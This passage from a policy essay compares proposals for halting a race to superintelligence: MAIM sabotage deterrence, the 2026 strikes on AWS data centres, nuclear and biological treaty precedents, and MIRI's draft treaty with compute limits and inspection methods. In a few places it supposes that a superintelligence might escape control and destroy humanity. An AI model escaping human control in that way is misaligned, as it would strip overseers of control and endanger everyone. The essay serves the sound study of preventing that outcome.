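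The power grid is a weak comparison, though. A nationwide blackout would be obvious within seconds, and an adversary has little to gain from one in peacetime. Automated research arrives gradually, and every country in the race would benefit from going slightly further than its rivals. The comparison with the law is weaker still. Courts settle what "reasonable" means in law, but no court could decide for China and the United States whether a project had gone too far.

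MIRI would draw the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can see both, and a state that caught a violation would have more time to respond. But countries would have to give up most further progress in frontier AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to keep competing in AI below their red line, so MIRI's version would stop much more of the race.

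### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Deterrence by denial convinces a rival that it will fail, while deterrence by punishment convinces it that retaliation would outweigh the gains from success. MAIM starts out as denial, because the threat is to wreck the AI project itself.

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project down. Developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to an earlier saved version if somebody corrupts a run. Malware that destroyed chips would probably not reach all of them before the operators noticed and switched off the power, and even Stuxnet left most of the centrifuges at Natanz intact. Air strikes also have to hit enough targets, and the RAND critics wrote that neither country could attack hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

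It is unclear whether a state would need to attack hundreds of sites. A single frontier training run may depend on a few enormous data centres, so a state that only wanted to interrupt it could attack those. To keep the rival from starting again elsewhere, it would have to attack many more.

MIRI also describes tabletop exercises in which people play the governments of the United States and China during an AI race. The players often sabotaged each other in secret, and both countries kept going at a slower pace. Sabotage didn't halt AI development in any of the exercises the essay draws on. This is weak evidence, because the players' choices reflect what they and the designers already believed, but it suggests that people who think hard about the problem don't expect sabotage to stop the race.

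Mutual sabotage has an advantage over a one-sided attack because it would slow both leaders instead of only changing who is ahead. It would not slow a third country unless someone threatened that country as well.

A delay might not deter anyone from trying. Rehman and his colleagues pointed out that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or carries on until somebody destroys it. If it would lose nothing else, it might as well carry on and hope to succeed. MIRI thinks a threat strong enough to outweigh the prize would have to include punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would make war more likely. But it acknowledges that leaders who dislike risk might not gamble hundreds of billions of dollars on a project that their rivals will probably wreck.

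Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The threat would force that state to spend money on defences, might push it towards less dangerous research methods, and would reveal its intentions if it ignored every warning. They hope MAIM can delay a destabilising project "for some years" while states work out something more stable. It would therefore halt the race only if states used that time to agree on a ban.

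### The danger of escalation

Any attack on an AI project could lead to retaliation, and fear of retaliation could keep the original threat from being credible. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear policy, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. American leaders might call China's bluff, or refuse to negotiate because giving in to threats would look weak at home.

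A threat to use missiles would be even harder to believe, because most people see training an AI as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change once governments grasp what superintelligence could do, and they regard a bid for dominance as the real aggression. They note that MAD would also have sounded absurd in 1930. But nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities before anyone built a doctrine around them, while states may have to accept MAIM before they have seen what superintelligence can do.

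Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. Poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments even if no one had proposed MAIM. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging the leading projects or stealing their models. Agreed warnings and a known escalation ladder would at least give everyone a chance to back down.

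This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the race would be peaceful without MAIM, but it doesn't settle whether adopting MAIM would help. A state that has declared when it will attack must be ready to do so, and it loses credibility if it hesitates after an ambiguous warning. An escalation ladder can slow events in a crisis only if both sides agree on which step they have reached.

### The attacks on Amazon's data centres in 2026

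On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Another drone damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon, and the Uptime Institute called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud providers.

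The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the firefighting did further harm. Banking apps and business services in the region stopped working, but the effects elsewhere were small. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) contrasts the strikes with earlier software faults at AWS, which caused outages around the world.

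The disruption in the Gulf lasted much longer than would be expected from an ordinary fault. Drones disrupted the Bahrain site again later in March, and by April the whole Bahrain region was offline. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reported that in September more than 130 services were still disrupted in the Emirates and 140 in Bahrain, and that AWS had restored only five in each. On 15 September AWS said that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or in one of its three zones in the Emirates. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reported that most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them.

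The attacks support the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that data centres are physically vulnerable. Data centres are hard to hide, and their fences, guards and cameras protect them from intruders, not from missiles. AWS had spread its equipment over separate sites so that one could fail without the others, but the damage in Bahrain was more than that design could withstand. AI data centres tend to be larger than the ones Iran hit, which makes them easier targets, and each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion.

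The attacks also show how work can survive the loss of a building. AWS told its customers to move, and most did. Moving would be harder for an AI developer that needed tens of thousands of scarce chips in one place.

Iran's attacks are a poor test of MAIM. Iran was retaliating in a war that had already started, and there is no sign that it wanted to stop anyone from building superintelligence. It also hit American property in two small neighbouring states, whereas an attack on a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia could bring a very different response.

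Investors' reactions are more informative. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a planned five-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi. By September it had not signed a lease, and the deal seemed to have stalled. Doug Madory, an internet analyst, compared data centres to ships in the Strait of Hormuz, where hitting two is enough to scare off the rest. Yet Amazon and Microsoft planned to open data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year, and Microsoft was building another in Abu Dhabi. Companies that avoid the Gulf can build somewhere safer, so the threat may change where they put their chips without reducing how many they buy.

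### Hiding, hardening and spreading out

Officials in the Emirates responded much as MAIM's critics would predict, by raising the idea of building data centres underground and placing defences against drones beside them. Burying a frontier data centre may be as slow and expensive as Hendrycks and colleagues say, but a country will be more willing to do so after drones have burned a neighbour's data centre.

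Wildeford and Delaney think developers may learn to train a model across many separate sites, which could weaken the threat further because no single building would be worth attacking. They also describe an alternative to MAIM in which the United States would protect its AI projects, hide how advanced they were, and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

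Two newer proposals from RAND aim to keep the peace by protecting AI development from attack. Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium" would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, and disperse and harden their data centres in case the promise is broken. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also draw on the Cold War. They want to make the AI industry resilient enough that rivals gain little by attacking it, without disrupting American progress in AI.

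These plans might well make war less likely, but they would not stop the race, and they would make it harder for anyone to stop it later. That is acceptable if superintelligence arrives as gradually as Mazarr expects and people can deal with its dangers one at a time. But if superintelligence might escape control and kill everyone, a data centre that nobody can shut down from outside is a serious problem.

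Hendrycks and colleagues would prefer that states agree to leave their AI projects exposed to sabotage. In his reply to Wildeford and Delaney, Hendrycks suggested that states might keep their chips in a few large data centres for this purpose, even if the technology no longer required it, and let other states see how many chips they had. Each state would gain by protecting its own data centres while its rival's stayed exposed, so both would want inspections to check that neither was cheating. Governments that trusted each other's inspectors enough for this could also use them to enforce a limit on the AI projects.

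## Two treaties against dangerous weapons: nuclear and biological

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, the IAEA inspects members' nuclear material. Only one country has left the NPT and built a bomb. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspection system. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, signed it, and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

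### The nuclear bargain

The NPT divides its members into two classes. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had already tested nuclear weapons, so they could keep them, but they had to work towards disarmament and help other members with peaceful nuclear technology. All other members promised never to seek nuclear weapons. Many of them thought this unfair, and Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*. More than 190 countries have joined anyway. The dispute continues, and the European Leadership Network's *Protecting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in turbulent times* (2026) reports that members preparing for the 2026 review conference failed to agree on any measures to strengthen the treaty.

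Each member without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors check that none of it has gone missing. Before 1991 they mostly checked whether declarations were correct. Iraq's secret programme showed that a state could declare its known sites accurately and omit others, so the agency also began to check that declarations were complete. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and which more than 130 countries have accepted. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the American think tank CSIS, acknowledges that inspectors still largely missed Syria's reactor.

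Exporting countries also restrict sales of sensitive nuclear equipment and material. The main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to do this after India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. These controls slow down a country that has to import, but a determined government can sometimes get around them, as North Korea did by making some of what it needed and buying some on the black market.

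In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do, although dozens have the money and skills to build them. Kennedy was describing a danger he wanted to avert, so the difference between 25 and nine does not measure what the treaty achieved. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy specialist at Harvard, thinks the current war has made an Iranian bomb more likely but is still willing to bet that only nine states will have nuclear weapons in the next decade, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*.

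### How North Korea got the bomb

North Korea asked the Soviet Union and China for help with nuclear weapons in the 1960s, and both refused. By the end of the 1970s it had decided to go ahead alone. It chose a reactor that ran on natural uranium and needed no heavy water, so the country depended very little on foreign suppliers. The project was not well hidden. A chapter published by Brookings (2016) describes photographs from 1980 showing reactor components beside a large hole at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang.

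In 1985 Moscow persuaded North Korea to join the NPT by promising it power reactors, but North Korea then put off inspections for seven years. *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (Miller and Narang, 2018) reports that when inspectors finally got in, they found that the country had probably made more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea also refused to let them into several suspicious sites. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty in 90 days, then suspended its withdrawal during talks with the United States. Washington wanted UN sanctions, but China opposed them, fearing that North Korea would collapse and send refugees across the border.

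The crisis peaked in the spring of 1994, when North Korea began unloading fuel from its reactor, a step towards extracting more plutonium. The Pentagon drew up a plan to destroy the site with cruise missiles and stealth aircraft. William Perry, then the defence secretary, thought the strike would succeed but decided against it because North Korea would probably retaliate against the South (*Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn't go to war*, Los Angeles Times, 2017). Seoul lies about thirty miles from the border, within range of thousands of North Korean artillery batteries. The Pentagon estimated that a war would kill or injure 52,000 American service members in its first three months (*Pentagon documents reveal how America once planned for a nuclear war*, The Week).

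South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, begged President Bill Clinton not to attack North Korea. Fourteen years later, Kim told an American diplomat privately that a strike would have left everyone better off. 38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026) treats Kim's refusal to risk war, which his next two successors shared, as the main reason North Korea got nuclear weapons. It contrasts South Korea with Israel, which attacked its rivals' programmes and accepted the consequences.

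Kim's regret is understandable, but he knew by then that North Korea had tested a bomb, and he never had to live through the war that a strike might have started. The comparison with Israel also somewhat overstates how well force worked, because Iraq built a bigger and better hidden programme after Israel bombed its reactor. Kim was not the only one holding Clinton back, either. Clinton cited "a sobering estimate of the staggering losses", as quoted in The National Interest, and former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and found the outline of a deal.

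Under that deal, the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil, two power reactors and better relations. Neither side kept to it fully. The United States delivered oil late, was slow to start on the reactors and lifted few sanctions, partly because Congress objected. North Korea secretly bought uranium enrichment technology from the black-market network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. The United States accused it of this in 2002, the deal collapsed, and North Korea left the NPT in 2003. It tested its first bomb in October 2006, 21 years after joining the treaty. The explosion yielded less than a kiloton, but later ones were much larger.

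Peh and Park argue in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that the NPT detected North Korea's breach well, although people often cite the case as proof that the treaty failed. Inspectors found discrepancies fourteen years before the country's first nuclear test. The governments they warned had plenty of time to act, but China would not support tough sanctions and nobody wanted to fight a war over the breach.

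### Whether the treaty made the difference

North Korea is one case out of more than 190, and the treaty's supporters prefer to focus on the others. But a country with no interest in nuclear weapons loses nothing by signing. If most members of the NPT are like that, they would not have built nuclear weapons even without the treaty.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get around this in 2016. They first used what was known about each country to estimate how likely it was to join the treaty in a given year. They then compared similar cases in which one country had joined and the other had not. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that they found a 6.65% chance of a non-member pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member.

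Two countries can look alike in the data even if their leaders differ in how much they want a bomb. Leaders who want one have good reason to hide it, so statistical studies can't fully adjust for this difference. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that the hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding, but the treaty's effect could still be much smaller than they estimated. Of the 13 statistical studies they reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. CSIS doubts that statistics can settle the question, because governments did not join the NPT at random.

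Some political scientists give more credit to American pressure. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy (2015) studied West Germany, which was interested in nuclear weapons between 1954 and 1969 despite an American promise to defend it. He concluded that West Germany gave them up because the United States combined that promise with a threat to withdraw its protection. In *Article Review 50*, Miller (2016) found the case convincing and noted that 12 of America's 27 Cold War clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons despite its protection. He wondered why West Germany had not seen the pressure coming, and suggested that the United States had no reputation for enforcing non-proliferation until the 1970s.

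That reputation is central to Nicholas Miller's own theory. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he argues that since the late 1970s American sanctions have failed to stop programmes already under way but have deterred other countries from starting them. Governments that rely on American trade or protection expect sanctions to hurt, so they never start. Only isolated regimes with little to lose go ahead, so sanctions look useless if one counts only the cases where the United States imposed them. Civilian nuclear power may strengthen this effect. Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that countries with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely than others to seek weapons, because the programmes attract monitoring and make sanctions more painful.

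In *Roundtable XI-9* (2019), Saunders, Coe and colleagues discuss Miller's later book on the subject. Julia Macdonald notes that exporters tightened their controls at about the same time as the United States began to use sanctions, so the two effects are hard to separate. Andrew Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union. He argues that if the United States had let its allies have the bomb, the Soviet Union would have done the same for its own, and both would have lost influence without gaining an advantage. Both therefore did better by keeping the bomb from allies and enemies alike.

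These explanations are more compatible than they sound. A threat of sanctions or abandonment works only if somebody notices the weapons programme. The NPT gave inspectors a right to look and gave other governments a rule to cite. The treaty probably reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, but with much help from two superpowers that could punish or reward almost every other country.

The distinction matters for AI because the United States could threaten to stop defending West Germany, but neither superpower could threaten the other that way, and the United States cannot threaten China that way now. Pressure from the two leading countries might keep a third from building superintelligence, but it would not give the leaders themselves a reason to stop. Coe's account is more encouraging on that point, as is Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which observes that the two superpowers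 cooperated despite hating each other because each expected to fare badly in a nuclear war.

### The biological convention and Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention goes further than the NPT in one respect, because it requires every member, without exception, to give up biological weapons. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

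The United States gave up little that it valued. President Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because they were unpredictable and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Soviet leaders signed the convention in 1972, but by 1974 they had set up Biopreparat, an agency that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. It secretly developed weapons from diseases including plague, anthrax and smallpox, alongside laboratories run by the defence ministry. Estimates of its staff are often between 30,000 and 40,000, and some put the whole Soviet programme at about 60,000.

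Western governments had one large clue, an anthrax leak from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk that killed at least 66 people in April 1979. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that plausible. An American team confirmed the leak only after the Cold War, when it was able to work in the city and showed that most of the victims had been downwind of the plant on the same day.

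In 1989, fourteen years after the convention took effect, Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He had run a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, and he described a programme far larger than Western intelligence had imagined. Britain and the United States pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private, and their experts visited some of the sites in 1991, but their Soviet hosts still denied everything. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. That year Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States and gave a fuller account.

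Moscow faced few consequences for the breach. Western leaders kept their complaints quiet because they wanted Gorbachev to stay in power and had other arms agreements to protect. Russia promised in 1992 to end the programme and accept visits, but the visits stopped within a few years and outsiders never got into its main military laboratories. American officials say that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

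The convention has done some good. *Our WMD treaties are working*, a review of agreements on weapons of mass destruction, counts it among those that have curbed the spread and use of such weapons. Few governments are known to have sought biological weapons, and none now admits to wanting them. As with the NPT, it is hard to tell how much of this is due to the treaty, because most governments, like Nixon, may have seen little use for these weapons anyway.

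### Whether inspectors would have caught it

Only the nuclear treaty provides for inspections, and nuclear material is also much easier to check than germs. The IAEA can weigh uranium and compare the amount with what a country has declared. It regards 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium as enough for a bomb. No comparable figure exists for germs, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a single vial. The tanks that grow anthrax can also make vaccines, and a plant can clean them between inspections.

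Inspectors can uncover evidence of a biological weapons program, as they did in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported tonnes of bacterial growth medium that its hospitals could not have used, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to having made biological weapons. But Iraq had just lost a war and was under severe sanctions. The inspectors could go almost anywhere, and nobody could have imposed such terms on the Soviet Union.

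Governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. They negotiated a protocol from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Today a handful of people work in Geneva to support the convention, while the IAEA employs about 2,500.

A weapon's military value makes countries more likely to seek it, but it also makes governments work harder to enforce a ban. Nuclear weapons are so useful that North Korea endured decades of isolation to get them, and so frightening that the superpowers paid for inspectors and pressured their own allies not to build them. Biological weapons tempted fewer countries, and governments put less effort into enforcement. A weakly enforced treaty like that can work well for decades among members with little interest in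 the weapon, but do almost nothing to stop a member that wants it.

### Where AI resembles nuclear technology

The nuclear comparison works best for chips. At least with current methods, AI developers need them just as bomb-makers need plutonium or enriched uranium. The supply of chips may be even easier to control, because it depends on fewer factories than the Nuclear Suppliers Group has ever had to watch. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so a country that lost access to new ones would fall behind, whereas weapons-grade uranium lasts for a very long time.

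Miller's argument about nuclear power might also apply to AI. A country whose hospitals, banks and factories relied on permitted AI running on imported chips would lose a lot if suppliers cut it off for breaking a ban.

After training, however, AI looks more like a biological weapon. A finished model can be copied on to a portable drive, much as a vial of anthrax can be used to grow a new stock, and the computers that run it may look like any others. Inspectors would have a fair chance of finding a large training run but would probably miss a stolen copy of the model.

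| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main bottleneck | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Skill in growing and spreading germs | Thousands of advanced chips |
| Can a small sample be multiplied? | No | Yes | Yes, once a model is trained |
| Peaceful use | Electricity, from material well below weapons grade | Vaccines and medicines, from the same equipment | Most of the economy, from ever more capable models |
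| Who has to give something up? | Mainly states without the bomb | Everyone | Everyone, starting with the leaders |
| Who checks? | The IAEA | Nobody | Nobody yet |
| Best-known breach | North Korea, found early and then sanctioned | The Soviet Union, confirmed late and barely punished | No worldwide ban to breach |

### Where the comparison fails

AI earns money for the companies that develop it, while nuclear weapons are an expense for the states that hold them. The NPT could offer its members nuclear power because power stations run on uranium enriched far below weapons grade. Nobody knows of a similar gap between very profitable AI and dangerous AI. An AI treaty could let companies keep selling their existing models, which would be generous compared with what the NPT offered, but each company would still expect its next model to earn more.

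This also changes domestic politics. One argument for the NPT is that the operators of nuclear power stations want their governments to comply, because a breach would cut off their fuel and equipment. But a ban on more capable models would be against the interests of the biggest AI companies, so they would probably lobby against it.

The amount of material needed for a simple bomb depends on physics and has not changed much since 1945. But a limit on chips weakens as algorithms improve, so governments would have to keep agreeing to lower it. The NPT's members have one fixed set of rules and already struggle to agree on anything new.

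The possibility that the first owner would gain an advantage is an even harder problem. By the time the NPT opened for signature in 1968, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, and the treaty let them keep their weapons. A ban on superintelligence would require the leading countries to give up something that neither has and both might want. The biological convention is a closer precedent for that, and the Soviet Union, one of its main sponsors, cheated on a vast scale. Many Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were secretly cheating too, and without inspectors neither side could prove otherwise.

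MIRI would answer that superintelligence is useless as a weapon if it kills whoever builds it. North Korea wanted a bomb so that its regime would survive, and a regime that believed MIRI would have no such reason to build superintelligence. If leaders shared that belief, a ban would be easier to keep than either weapons treaty. But a government that thinks it can control superintelligence will see a chance to gain an advantage that every other country has agreed to give up.

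An AI ban would also have to succeed more often than the NPT has, because the world has survived the NPT's failures but might not survive a single failure to stop a superintelligence. Only one member has left the treaty and tested a bomb in 56 years, a rate of about 1.8% a year. If an AI ban failed at that rate, it would have roughly a 70% chance of lasting twenty years. But a worldwide ban would also have to stop countries that refused to sign. India, South Africa and Pakistan all built their first nuclear explosives outside the treaty after it took effect. Including them brings the total to four failures in 56 years, which lowers the chance of twenty years without a failure to about 25%. Four cases are far too few for a reliable forecast, and a government that feared extinction might try much harder to prevent another failure.

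It would also have to act much faster. Fourteen years passed between the first clear evidence against North Korea and its first nuclear test. If a country with enough chips were only six months behind the leaders when it broke a ban, governments could not spend the first year debating sanctions.

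## A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

In November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the full text of a draft treaty that would ban superintelligence. It has fifteen articles, most with notes on their reasons and precedents. Scher and colleagues, who wrote it, describe its numbers as best guesses that negotiators should revise. The draft limits both the computing power used to train an AI and the research that makes training more efficient, because developers could get around a limit on either one alone.

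### What the draft forbids

The draft defines superintelligence as any AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test an AI for that ability or predict it before training, so the rules are based on the size of a training run, measured by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Free, with no approval needed |
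| Training from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. People could keep using those models, since many are free to download and no government could recall every copy. But the last rule would stop anyone from improving them much. Scher and colleagues set the main limit below the current frontier because nobody knows where the danger starts, and because better methods will make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable by the time a treaty takes effect.

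The research ban covers work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers better AI chips, new ways to manufacture them, and methods for training a model across scattered computers, which would make compliance with the other rules harder to check. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal, and the treaty's technical body could allow large training runs for things like self-driving cars.

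### Who would run it

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. Both would have to agree on every decision, and either could veto the technical body. Other countries could join and suggest amendments, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the Council agreed on it. This arrangement is even more unequal than the NPT, which has two classes of members. Scher and colleagues defend it by arguing that it reflects where power over AI lies and allows the rules to be changed quickly.

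Members could keep buying and using AI chips under supervision, but they would normally refuse to supply chips or the machines that make them to countries outside the treaty. The NPT similarly offers its members civilian nuclear technology. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but many governments don't recognise it as a state. The draft therefore suggests that Taiwan accept inspections, as it already does for its nuclear facilities, without signing the treaty.

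A country that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its larger clusters of AI chips. But a government that had decided to build superintelligence would be unlikely to announce it a year ahead. According to the draft's own notes, sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The draft allows force as a last resort against a state that defies the ban.

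### Finding the chips

Any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared building open to inspectors. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, as cloud-computing customers already do. Sixteen H100s are worth about half a million dollars, so the rule would affect almost no households.

The limit of 16 makes more sense alongside the limits on training. If an H100 can perform 10^15 operations a second and a training run uses 40% of that capacity, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10^15 useful operations a second. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^24 in about five years. The largest legal undeclared cluster could carry out a run that inspectors ought to see, but a banned run would take impractically long. Scher and colleagues get shorter times, about a week and two years, because they assume 50% use and less precise arithmetic, which H100s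 do twice as fast.

Large clusters are easy to find. A hundred thousand H100s use 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines, the substations and the heat. Inspectors could also visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use similar amounts of electricity, to check that nobody had converted one into a data centre. Intelligence agencies can probably find clusters of 10,000 chips this way. Whether they could find clusters of 1,000 is unclear. Clusters below 100 are difficult to find, and the search depends on sales records, informers, undercover operations and interviews with the technicians who install the equipment.

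Under the draft, inspectors would start with the largest sites. They would reach every cluster above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Reaching the smallest would take two years, although the treaty text requires members to register every covered cluster within 120 days. Most AI chips are in a small number of large data centres, so most would come under supervision quickly.

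Covering most chips may not be enough, because the danger depends on how many stay hidden, not their share of the total. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If the search missed 1% of those, 1,000 to 10,000 would remain hidden, and even 1,000 could finish a banned training run of 10^24 FLOP in about a month.

### Checking what the chips do

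Once inspectors have found a data centre, they have to tell whether it is running existing models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviewed the ways to do this and found that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately, but most of the technical methods needed years of research.

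One of the simpler technical methods is to restrict the cables between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while answering a user's question only requires sending text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still serve customers but could not usefully join a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment.

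Another method works like an audit. The operator records every job its chips do, and inspectors rerun a sample to check the records. If the records account for enough of the chips' time, too little is left for a banned run. But the inspectors would need a data centre that both the American and Chinese governments trusted with their companies' secrets, which would be difficult to build.

Chips might one day report their own location, which could be checked by timing how long signals take to travel between the chip and servers in known places. A cheat who extracted a chip's secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so chips would need much better protection against tampering. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring device in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later Scher and colleagues still expected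 good tamper-resistant mechanisms to take two to five years, and knew of no significant progress on them.

| | Ready, or nearly so | Still to be built |
|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Inspections, cameras, sales records, satellites | Chips that securely report where they are |
| Checking their use | Inspectors on site, slower cables, switching chips off | Trusted data centres for rerunning jobs, tamper-proof monitors |
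| Checking research | Whistleblowers, interviews, spying, signed declarations by staff | Reliable automated review of code, proof of which data trained a model |

If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the draft requires the owner to switch the chips off. This rule makes compliance much easier to check in the treaty's early years, though it could be very expensive for the companies that own the chips. The draft is more lenient with military and intelligence data centres, where foreign inspectors might get less physical access. No government would sign without an exception like this, but a state would also be most likely to hide a project in those data centres.

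### Checking the researchers

Research leaves fewer traces than a data centre. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check whether people are doing forbidden research. He considers three kinds of violator: a government with a secret project, a known AI company, and a few academics acting alone.

Known companies are the easiest to watch. The treaty's inspectors could work inside them full time, as inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Software could check a company's code and report only whether it contained a forbidden method, so foreigners would see nothing else. Scher prefers automated checks for this reason, but notes that inspectors would have to be sure that the software checked everything and that nobody could trick it.

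He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary spying would work best against secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer their families asylum. An engineer who believed that a secret project might kill everyone would have an unusually strong reason to report it.

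Inspectors could also use the large, supervised data centres to catch people developing training methods in secret elsewhere. A hidden team might develop a better method on a few chips, but would then want thousands of chips to make full use of it. If the team rented them from a supervised data centre, inspectors who read the training code would find a method that nobody had published or approved. This check would fail if the team had a large secret data centre of its own.

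A hidden team with only a few chips could probably go on finding minor improvements but would struggle to find, or at least to confirm, a major one. Scher cites work by his colleague Peter Barnett, who found that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight is half the number that the treaty would allow in an unsupervised cluster. But researchers at the University of Chicago report in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances took a great deal of compute to develop and test.

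The draft's weakest verification measure is its procedure for inspecting suspicious sites. A member could ask for a "challenge inspection", and the suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block any inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members have a right to request challenge inspections and the host can't refuse, although no member has ever used this right. Under the draft, the two countries that most need to check each other would have to rely mainly on their own spies, though it forbids each country to obstruct the other's.

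Automated AI research could soon change what inspectors have to look for. The 2025 draft focuses on training because AIs that summer did not obviously seem able to do much AI research. In 2026 Scher expected that by the time any agreement took effect, AI systems would be doing a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it. Governments could monitor AI systems more closely than people without violating anyone's rights, but a copied AI is much harder to find than a person. A secret project that used one would also need no human experts, who might reveal it. The project would still need chips, so Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

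### How quickly the limits would wear out

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, the requirement falls a hundredfold in about 4.2 years. A model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would then take 10^22 and no longer need approval. If the cut is sixfold a year, this takes about 2.6 years. The limit on chips weakens at the same speed. Even at the threefold rate, a training run that would take 16 H100s five years today would take them about 200 days in two years' time.

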